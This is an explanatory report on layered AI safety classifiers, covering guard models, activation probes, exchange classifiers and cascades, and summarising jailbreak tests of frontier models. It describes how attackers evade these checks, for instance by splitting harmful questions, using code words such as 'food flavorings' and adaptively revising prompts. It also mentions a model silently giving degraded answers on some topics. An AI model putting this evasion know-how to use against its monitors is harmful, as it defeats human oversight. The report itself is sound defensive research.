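Anthropic's classifiers each detect a particular danger, while a general guard model covers many kinds of harm. Developers can download a general guard model and use it with almost any chatbot. Meta started this line of open models with *Llama Guard* (2023), a version of Llama 2 with about 7 billion parameters. It labels a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe based on a list of risk categories. The list is part of the model's instructions, so a developer can edit it without retraining, though the model will be most reliable on the categories it was trained on.

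Llama Guard is now in its fourth version, and other groups have built similar classifiers with added features. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes WildGuard, which also reports whether the main model refused. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), PolyGuard extended moderation to 17 languages.

Most older guard models can judge only finished text. *NExT-Guard* (2026) puts Llama Guard 4, WildGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard in this group. Alibaba's Qwen team addressed this limitation with a streaming guard, which judges an answer as it is generated. The team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with two small classification layers. One judges the user's prompt, and the other labels each token of the answer as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial.

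To train such a model, developers need to know where in an answer the harm begins. The Qwen team had a model continue an unsafe answer from every point, then used another version of the guard to judge the continuations and locate the first unsafe token. *HaloGuard 2.0* avoids this search by generating training answers in which the harm begins at a known place. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains the guard to forecast whether the answer will become harmful, which is close to what Anthropic's output classifier does.

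A guard model has to cover many subjects, and a provider worried about chemical weapons may need a finer distinction than "dangerous content". Sharma and colleagues compared their specially trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger general model that was only prompted for the task. They tried it with instructions alone, with written reasoning, and with 32 worked examples. The smaller trained classifiers stopped more attacks than all three versions, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less to run. The comparison did not include Llama Guard.

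### Probes on internal activations

A probe reads the main model's activations, which form a long list of numbers for each token. The simplest probe averages these lists over the whole text, multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the text resembles the attacks in the training data. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only this small calculation.

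*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash and looked only at inputs. The main difficulty was long prompts. They placed harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A probe that takes a plain average over all tokens will almost certainly miss a 90-token request in a 900,000-token prompt, because the request makes up only one ten-thousandth of the average.

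Taking the single highest score avoids this, but a million harmless tokens offer a million chances for a false alarm. The researchers' chosen probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these. They compared it with several alternatives:

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Long attacks missed | Reworded attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
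| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest value of a running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Chosen probe, highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe was trained only on short prompts, but it handled long ones about as well as Gemini did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

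Attacks were much harder to detect when a language model had rewritten the harmful request as part of a longer narrative, and the chosen probe missed more than four in ten of these. It also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt.

The linear probe with a running average caught far more of the reworded attacks, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about cybersecurity. The researchers chose the thresholds with a formula that weights a false alarm on unrelated traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare.

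A cascade gave the best results. It accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone. The margins of error overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the cascade clearly saves compute by not running Gemini on most prompts. Google has since put probes of this kind into the public versions of Gemini.

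### Cost, context and updating

| Design | Cost of each check | What it can see | How to update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General guard model | A run of another language model | The text of a prompt or an answer | Edit the categories or retrain |
| Classifier for one danger | A run of another language model, often a small one | The input or the answer, depending on the classifier | Rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain |
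| Probe | Very little | Activations that reflect what the main model has read so far | Retrain for each new policy and each new main model |

A guard model suits a small company that has neither the data to train its own classifier nor access to the main model's activations. A large provider can combine a probe with a specialised classifier. The designs are also beginning to merge. For example, *PGuard* (2026) reads the main model's activations at every token, as a probe does, and can pass suspicious text to a separate guard model that reasons about it.

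Written rules make a specialised classifier fairly quick to change. After Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier in less than three weeks. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. A fix for one jailbreak can therefore make the classifier worse for honest users until the developers refine it.

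Probes take little compute to run, but each works with only one model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that also applies only one fixed policy. Extending it to biological weapons would require new training data, a clear policy and separate tests. Its developers hope to build probes that accept written instructions, so that they wouldn't need to train one for every policy.

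### What happens after a hit

When a score passes the threshold, the provider's software can refuse the request, stop the answer, send the request to another model or only log the event.

The simplest response is to refuse before any text appears. Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API, the interface for other software, then receive a normal reply with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the classifier acts later, the answer breaks off and carries the same stop reason. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that this has been possible since the Claude 4 models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the unfinished text.

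Fable 5 introduced a milder alternative to refusing flagged requests. When its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. An honest user who sets off a false alarm still gets an answer, so the provider can set a lower threshold for flagging requests than it could with outright refusals. This is safe only if the weaker model cannot give the dangerous help or has safeguards that prevent it.

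Which weaker model takes over now depends on the subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Opus 5 takes over for biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The software blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning without switching to another model. The classifiers also check files, web pages and saved memory, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a switch.

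A switch to the weaker model can happen in the middle of an answer. If the answer is streaming through the API, the weaker model continues from the text already on the screen. Otherwise, the software drops the unfinished text and the weaker model starts again. For about an hour afterwards, later messages in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model, which avoids repeating a check that would probably have the same result.

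A visible response has the drawback of showing an attacker that the latest attempt failed. Anthropic makes some of these attempts cost money by charging for requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears. It does this in categories where false alarms are rare, including biology, but not in cybersecurity, where harmless work triggers the classifier more often.

A provider can also respond without telling the user. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An honest user cannot tell such an answer from an ordinary mistake. Anthropic now lists some of these requests among those that lead to a visible switch.

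With a silent flag, the provider sends the answer unchanged and records the hit for later review. Because a false alarm does not interrupt anyone's work, silent flags are useful when a single message is too ambiguous to block.

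## What does one classifier catch when the other misses?

Each classifier lets through some attacks that the other can stop, because an input classifier doesn't check the answer and an output classifier doesn't check the question. The benefit of using both depends on how often they miss the same attacks.

### What each classifier cannot see

An input classifier has to decide before the model answers, so it can miss a harmful answer to an ordinary question. Suppose a student asks why a factory accident killed so many people. The input classifier should let the question through. One model might answer by describing locked exits and broken alarms, but another might explain the chemistry in so much detail that an output classifier should block the answer.

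Anthropic reports that attackers testing its safeguards got a model to use "food flavorings" as a code name for chemical reagents. If a model then explains how to mix and heat these "flavorings", an output classifier that reads only the answer will mistake it for cookery, because it hasn't read the message that set up the code.

A prompt alone is a poor guide to whether the answer will be harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested 6,000 prompts on seven open-weight models. About 53% of the prompts were labelled "malicious", but only 3.7% of the answers were harmful. The prompt's label matched the answer's label 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Part of this mismatch comes from the labels, since in two of the four prompt sources "malicious" meant an attempt to override instructions, which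 need not involve anything dangerous. Whether a prompt got a harmful answer also depended heavily on the model. Of the 509 prompts that got a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 got one from all seven.

Mishra and colleagues then trained five classifiers and tested them on prompts with and without the answer. For four of the five, adding the answer raised precision from 46–49% to 58–64%. Classifiers trained on prompts alone might have done better without the answer, but the researchers did not train any.

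*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared blocking at the input, at the output and at both. Blocking only at the output preserved more useful answers than the other two approaches, because the model dealt safely with many questions that an input filter would have blocked. Blocking at both reduced users' exposure to harmful text. The researchers also point out that a check on the answer comes too late if the model has already acted through a tool, for example by deleting a file.

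### The arithmetic of two checks

If each classifier misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, the second misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first, so 1% of all attacks (0.1 × 0.1) get past both.

If the misses are correlated, more attacks get through. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses. Then

P(both miss) = *p₁p₂* + ρ · √[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) · *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)]

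The correlation is 0 if the classifiers miss attacks independently, and 1 if they miss exactly the same attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks, the square root is 0.09. With a correlation of 0.5, the share of attacks that get past both is then 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that get past both | Share of the first classifier's misses that the second catches |
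|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second classifier is still worth having because it nearly halves the number of successful attacks. But a provider that multiplied the two miss rates would expect a tenfold reduction.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of checks on AI agents, found results close to this example. Yang collected 560 actions that a safeguard ought to block, of the kind that might delete a company's database or publish a password. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, the two together would have missed 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Yang then paired one of the judges with a set of 174 text-matching rules that missed 13.4% on their own. This pair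 missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang also calculated how many independent layers would let through as much as each combination did. Two AI judges performed like 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, while the rules and one judge performed like 1.8 to 2.1. Nobody was trying to beat these checks, so the numbers measure ordinary mistakes.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested combinations of guard models against known jailbreaks, measuring attack success as the share of harmful goals reached within a fixed number of queries. Two input guards together reduced attack success by 82.3%, and two output guards reduced it by 83.7%. All four reduced it by 94.6%, which leaves 5.4% of the original successes. If the two pairs missed attacks independently, only 2.9% would remain. The comparison is rough, because each figure is an average over five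 kinds of attack on two old models, but the gap is in the same direction as in Yang's study. On the newer GPT-5.4-mini, the four guards cut attack success by 92.3%. They wrongly blocked 8% of a set of harmless prompts written to look alarming.

### Why the misses overlap

Developers often train both classifiers on examples from the same source. If that source contains no attacks in a certain style, neither classifier learns to recognise it. Two classifiers built from the same base model also share its weaknesses, such as poor performance in a rare language. A single disguise can make both the question and the answer look harmless.

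Using a second classifier from another company may not solve this. In Yang's tests, pairs of judges that included a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were equivalent to 1.3 to 1.4 layers, about the same as pairs of Claude models.

Some attacks are also harder than others for any classifier to recognise. Yang estimates that this shared difficulty accounts for between 32% and 62% of the extra joint misses, depending on the method of measurement. Yang found no sign that disguised commands were especially likely to fool two judges at once, but this test included at most three joint misses.

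A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will add to another classifier. When Yang gave the rule-based layer extra rules for cloud computing, its miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three AI judges had let through. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the bad actions but still caught a few that the judges had missed. A layer that is independent of the others can also miss a lot. The main rules missed 53% of one set of actions that they did not cover.

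### What happens when someone attacks the whole stack

An attacker can search for inputs that get past every check at once. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) studied this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model that is fairly easy to jailbreak. The safeguards were a guard model, two probes, two filters for odd-looking text, a system prompt that encouraged refusals, and a method that sends the model several altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of its replies.

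The researchers used 100 harmful goals and an automated attack that knew which safeguard it faced. They ran the attack three times with different random starting points, and measured overlap in three ways:

| What they compared | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Attacked each safeguard separately and compared which goals succeeded | Correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between safeguards, leaving out the guard model |
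| Prompts | Gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts | The guard model blocked 786, and two other safeguards blocked none |
| Whole stacks | Attacked several safeguards running together | Without the guard model, 57.3% of attempts succeeded, against a prediction of 47.3% |

The correlations between goals are weaker evidence of shared blind spots than they appear, because some goals are easier to reach than others even without safeguards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguards, the successes in any two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that level by more than 0.026, which is well within the random variation. Adjusting for how easy each goal was to reach on the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation. The safeguards were not independent, but the experiment could not show that their designs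 caused the overlap.

On the shared prompts, the two safeguards that blocked nothing had a correlation of 1, because both passed every prompt to the same model and returned its answer. A high correlation may therefore mean only that neither safeguard is blocking anything.

The researchers predicted the attack success rate for the whole stack by counting the goals on which every safeguard had failed when tested alone. The real stack did worse than predicted. Without the guard model, the six remaining safeguards together let through 57.3% of attempts, while the best of the six alone let through 64.7%. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger member alone. With the guard model included, all seven layers let through 2.3%, too close to the guard model's own 3.0% to show that the other six helped.

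The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, while the unprotected model refused 8. When the safeguards were tested separately, only 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. The other 23 refusals appeared when the safeguards ran together, because some safeguards change what the model receives and so affect the others.

How well the guard model worked depended on the attack. The first attack got past it 3.0% of the time, which made the rest of the stack seem unnecessary. A second attack, in which a language model revised its own attempts, got past it 19.3% of the time with about a thirtieth as many tries. A provider that had tested only the first attack would have overestimated the guard, its best layer.

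These results come from small, old models and mostly weak safeguards, so the percentages are weak evidence about large providers' systems. The method also needs safeguards that fail fairly often, because correlations between very rare misses can't be measured. But the gap between predicted and actual failure rates also appeared on a second, better-protected model, Llama 2, where six safeguards let through 6.3% of attempts when the separate tests had predicted 1.3%.

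### A hardened prompt with a check on the answer

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) examines what a check on the answer adds to a defence in the prompt. It uses two models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The defence in the prompt marks the user's message as data that the model should not take instructions from, and adds a reminder of the safety rules. The same model then rereads its answer in a new context, without the user's message, and judges whether the answer is harmful.

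The researchers tested 300 harmful goals, first with one fixed prompt for each goal and then with another language model that could revise its prompt up to ten times. The table shows the share of goals reached:

| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, up to ten tries | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, up to ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder only | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
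| Marking the user's message only | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both, plus the check on the answer | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Most of the improvement from layering came from the check on the answer. On Qwen with fixed prompts, the attack success rate was 20.3% with marking alone and 18.3% with marking and the reminder together. Adding the check lowered it to 9.7%. Marking and the reminder both rely on the model to follow instructions, so they tend to fail on the same attacks. In the ten-try test on Qwen, 73% of the goals that got past the marking also got past the reminder. The check is less likely to fail on those same attacks because it never reads the attacker's message.

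The defence still failed on nearly half of the goals on Qwen, which checked its own work and could catch only what it recognised as harmful. On Llama, the full defence had the lowest attack success rate, but the difference between its 11.7% and the simple reminder's 16.3% could be due to chance. False refusals on a set of harmless but alarming-looking prompts rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The prompt measures caused most of these.

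Hiding the model's replies from the attacker gave little protection. In a sample of 100 goals on Qwen, an attacker who learned only that each attempt had failed achieved 41, compared with 48 for an attacker who could read the replies.

### One classifier that reads both sides

A classifier that reads only the answer is protected from the attacker's arguments, but it also misses the meaning of a coded answer. Anthropic ran into this problem with its first generation of classifiers, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past them. In one, the attacker scattered pieces of a harmful question through a long, harmless text, and the model put them together only while answering. In the other, the model disguised its answer, as in the food flavourings example. Attackers could combine the two methods so that neither the input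 classifier nor the output classifier had anything suspicious to read.

Disguises like these make the model's answers worse. The researchers tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. The large difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

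Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier. It reads the user's message first and then, as the model writes, reads each new batch of tokens together with the conversation so far. A question scattered in pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to assemble it, and a coded answer is easier to understand next to the message that set up the code. The exchange classifier needed no special training. The researchers let their existing input classifier, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, read the answers as well.

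They then paid outside testers to attack the old pair of classifiers and the new exchange classifier with eight questions about weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Per thousand attempts, the testers found about half as many high-risk jailbreaks against the exchange classifier as against the old pair. Four jailbreaks of the old pair worked on all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one jailbreak of the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

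The improvement raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%, because it replaced the old output classifier with a larger, Haiku-sized model that read every answer.

### The cascade

To save compute, Anthropic put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier checks all traffic and sends about 10% of it to the large one, which makes the final decision. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one. If the large one uses 1 unit per conversation, the cascade uses about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. The cascade, a newer large classifier and more efficient software together cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

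When either of two classifiers can block an answer, an attack gets through only if both miss it. In a cascade, an attack gets through if either classifier misses it. With two independent miss rates of 10%, the first arrangement lets through 1% of attacks and the cascade lets through 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 19%. Unlike in the first arrangement, correlation between the misses reduces the share of attacks that get past a cascade. At a correlation of 0.5, that share is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.055 = 14.5%.

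The first classifier in a cascade therefore has to miss as few attacks as possible. It can be oversensitive, because a false alarm at this stage only triggers a second check. Anthropic set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal red-teaming data.

In an early version of their defence, Bayoumi and colleagues used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and these led to 73% of the successful attacks on that version. The researchers removed the classifier and applied the defence to every prompt.

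Anthropic's cascade held up about as well as the single exchange classifier in the paid tests. In those tests, no jailbreak got the model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red teamers working outside that programme did find universal jailbreaks, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Adding a probe

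In the final version a probe does the first check, at almost no extra cost. Like the earlier output classifier, it learns from a label for the whole text, so a simple training method would penalise it for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer. The researchers made two changes. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not set off an alarm, and they gave more weight in training to the places where the averaged score was high:

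L = the sum over *t* of *wₜ* · BCE(*y*, σ(*zₜ*)), where *wₜ* is proportional to exp(*zₜ*/τ)

Here *zₜ* is the averaged score at token *t*, σ converts it to a probability, *y* is the label for the exchange, and τ controls how sharply the weight rises with the score. The researchers set τ to 1, so a token with a score of 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one with a score of −4. As a result, the harmless opening of a harmful answer hardly affects training, while a high score in a harmless exchange is penalised heavily. Each change improved the probe, and using both worked best.

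The researchers compared the probe with two separate classifiers, one of them Haiku-sized, on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-sized classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. All three were trained on much the same data, so the lower correlation seems to come from the probe reading activations instead of text. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku-sized classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, and took less compute. The researchers chose the best weights on the same data they used for the test, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

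In the version built for real use, the probe watches every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The software then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, and the software compares this with the threshold. The probe cannot block anything by itself, unlike the probe in Kramár and colleagues' cascade.

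*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares all four systems. It gives compute as a percentage of what the old pair used:

| System | Compute | High-risk jailbreaks found | Per thousand attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
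| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system is the one that adds only about 1% to the main model's compute.

Anthropic advertises an 87% fall in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the rate for the system it published in 2025. The old pair of classifiers in this comparison had stricter limits on false alarms and refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system refused slightly more than the two versions before it. Its 0.05% rate was measured in December 2025, in a month-long trial in which the classifiers scored real traffic without blocking it.

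The security results are based on very few jailbreaks. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, and no universal one. If the system had been as weak as the old pair of classifiers, they would have expected to find about four in that many attempts. Even then, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time, assuming that each discovery was independent. Together, the three newer systems provide stronger evidence for reading both sides of the conversation, with eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts against 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. This comparison is also inexact, because the test questions and rewards changed along the way.

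### What a provider loses by merging two checks

Replacing two classifiers with a single exchange classifier makes sense if the new one misses fewer attacks than got past both of the old ones. If the old classifiers each missed 10% of attacks, the exchange classifier would have to miss fewer than 5.5% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5, or fewer than 1% if their misses were independent. Anthropic made the change after finding attacks that got past both classifiers, and a second classifier adds least when it misses the same attacks as the first.

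Merging the input and output classifiers into one exchange classifier removes a check that never read the attacker's message. The exchange classifier reads everything the user writes, including any text meant to mislead it. Cunningham and colleagues note that a provider could run an output classifier alongside it, but they tested the exchange classifier alone because this was simpler. Their results therefore don't show how many more attacks adding an output classifier would catch.

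Two separate systems are also less vulnerable to software faults than a single system, because a bug like the one in Anthropic's earlier tests can disable one and leave the other working.

Adding the probe brings back some variety, but the design relies heavily on the probe. An attack that keeps the probe's score low enough never reaches the classifier. If an attack does reach the classifier, the probe still supplies more than half of the final score.

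Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its answers, but experiments by Alotaibi and Ahmed give some reason to doubt this. The better of their two probes blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but none of the 300 that their automated attack generated against it on Vicuna. That probe read only the prompt, and only one layer of a small model. Anthropic's probe reads every layer of a far larger model and monitors the answer as well, and the system that includes it had one serious failure in 1,736 hours of attacks. But the testers were attacking the whole system, so their results don't show how well the probe would resist an attack aimed specifically at it.

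## How well do layered classifiers hold up against a determined attacker?

A determined attacker keeps trying, so even a small chance of success on each attempt adds up. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of getting through, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

With a 1% chance per attempt, 69 attempts give even odds of success and 100 attempts give 63%.

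| Chance per attempt | Attempts for even odds | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 16 | 67 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

A person can send 69 messages in an afternoon, and a program can send 3,000 unattended. On these assumptions, a classifier that makes each attempt one-tenth as likely to succeed forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts, but does not stop the attack.

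### Why real attempts are not independent

Repetition is less effective than the formula predicts, because a classifier that has blocked a prompt once will nearly always block it again, and because some harmful goals are harder to reach than others. Suppose that half of all goals are out of reach, and that each attempt at the other half has a 2% chance of success. The average chance is still 1%, but 100 attempts at every goal would reach only 43% of them, rather than the 63% the formula predicts.

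In the bounty experiment by Guo and colleagues, 0.4% of attempts succeeded, and attackers made an average of 52 attempts per task. With these figures, the formula predicts success on about 19% of tasks, but the attackers succeeded on only 11.7%, probably because their successes clustered on the easier tasks.

Attackers who learn from earlier attempts are more likely to succeed. For example, an attacker with a 1% chance of success on each of the first 50 attempts, who then learns enough to have a 5% chance on each of the next 50, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

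In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowledge helps an attacker. They work with FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tested four leading models in July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen with expert guidance. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

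| Model | Random attacks that were universal jailbreaks | Expert-guided attacks that were universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On the two weaker models, expert guidance made an attack 12 to 26 times more likely to be a universal jailbreak. The experts' advantage came mostly from knowing which techniques to leave out. They did not find different weaknesses, since expert and random attacks did best in almost exactly the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

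An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, as FAR.AI defines it, can expect it to work on more than three in four further questions in the domain. The effort needed to find the first such jailbreak is therefore a better measure of a defence than the average success rate per attempt.

### How long skilled testers need

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured attackers' effort in working time. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* put the improvement between model generations at roughly 40-fold. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, gave more detail. Two later results cover OpenAI's 2026 models.

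| What UK AISI tested | Time to find a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Models released about six months apart, 2025 | 10 minutes for the earlier, 7 hours for the later |
| Different kinds of request, 2025 | 10 minutes for some harmful content, 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Different providers' latest models, 2025 | About 30 minutes for some, about 5 hours for others |
| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks, 2026 | 6 hours |
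| GPT-5.6, cyberattacks, 2026 | Often within hours, in every round of tests |

UK AISI broke every system it tested. The 2026 figures show no further jump like the one in 2025, but the comparison is loose because the tests covered different models and subjects.

The 2025 gains came from deliberate work on safeguards. According to Davies, a model's general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Companies had concentrated on a few dangerous subjects and left others much easier to attack.

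That unevenness also affects how to read jailbreak claims on social media. Davies describes models that look robust in the developer's own report, but people soon post examples of toxic answers from them. Such a post may be genuine but provide no evidence about the weapons safeguards, since the person may have chosen a subject that the provider guards lightly. A claimed jailbreak is unconfirmed until someone else has reproduced it, checked that the answers are correct, and established which subjects it covers.

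According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

### Why two tests of the same model disagree

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, while UK AISI found one in every round of its tests. FAR.AI had also found none in GPT-5.5, which UK AISI had jailbroken in six hours. The two organisations simulated different kinds of attacker.

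FAR.AI's software sent fixed attacks, sometimes with a prepared follow-up message, and never revised them in response to the model's answers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, explains that the group deliberately did not run the hardest possible test. The results therefore show how well a model withstands someone who collects and combines known tricks.

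UK AISI's testers changed their methods as they went and had information that no outsider gets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card says they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and see at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Their jailbreaks worked on long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, and appeared to leave the model as capable as before. OpenAI had worked to fix the reported jailbreaks by launch, so FAR.AI may also have faced somewhat better safeguards. UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

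A skilled outsider would probably need longer than UK AISI did, but could get further than FAR.AI's fixed attacks did. Neither test shows how much longer, because nobody has published a comparison of the same testers working with and without inside information.

FAR.AI's zeros are also limited by sample size. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so even a tenth of that share would mean about 30,000 working attacks. To allow for this, FAR.AI estimates only a minimum cost for the strong models. Finding a universal jailbreak of either one by random search would cost at least $14,000, compared with $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5.

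Another outside study suggests that adaptive attackers are the main remaining problem. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful goals. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed disguises almost never worked. Most of the successes came from attacks that repeatedly revised their prompts. A panel of three AI models judged success by majority vote. A later version of the study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), required at least four of five judges to agree.

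Automated search has beaten strong classifiers that judge each request alone. In February 2026, UK AISI announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### General-purpose filters

A company that downloads a general filter can expect less protection than the largest providers get from classifiers built for one danger. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reviewed such filters in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* and found that many generalise poorly from one model or type of attack to another. For example, a filter that looks for improbable text can catch attacks containing strings of gibberish but misses those written in ordinary prose.

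Wang and colleagues also separate two measures. The pass rate is the share of attacks that the filter lets through, while the attack success rate is the share that both pass the filter and get a harmful answer from the model. If a filter passes 40% of attacks and the model refuses three-quarters of those, the attack success rate is 10%. A buyer who sees only the 10% might overestimate the filter, and more attacks would succeed if they used it with a model that refuses less often.

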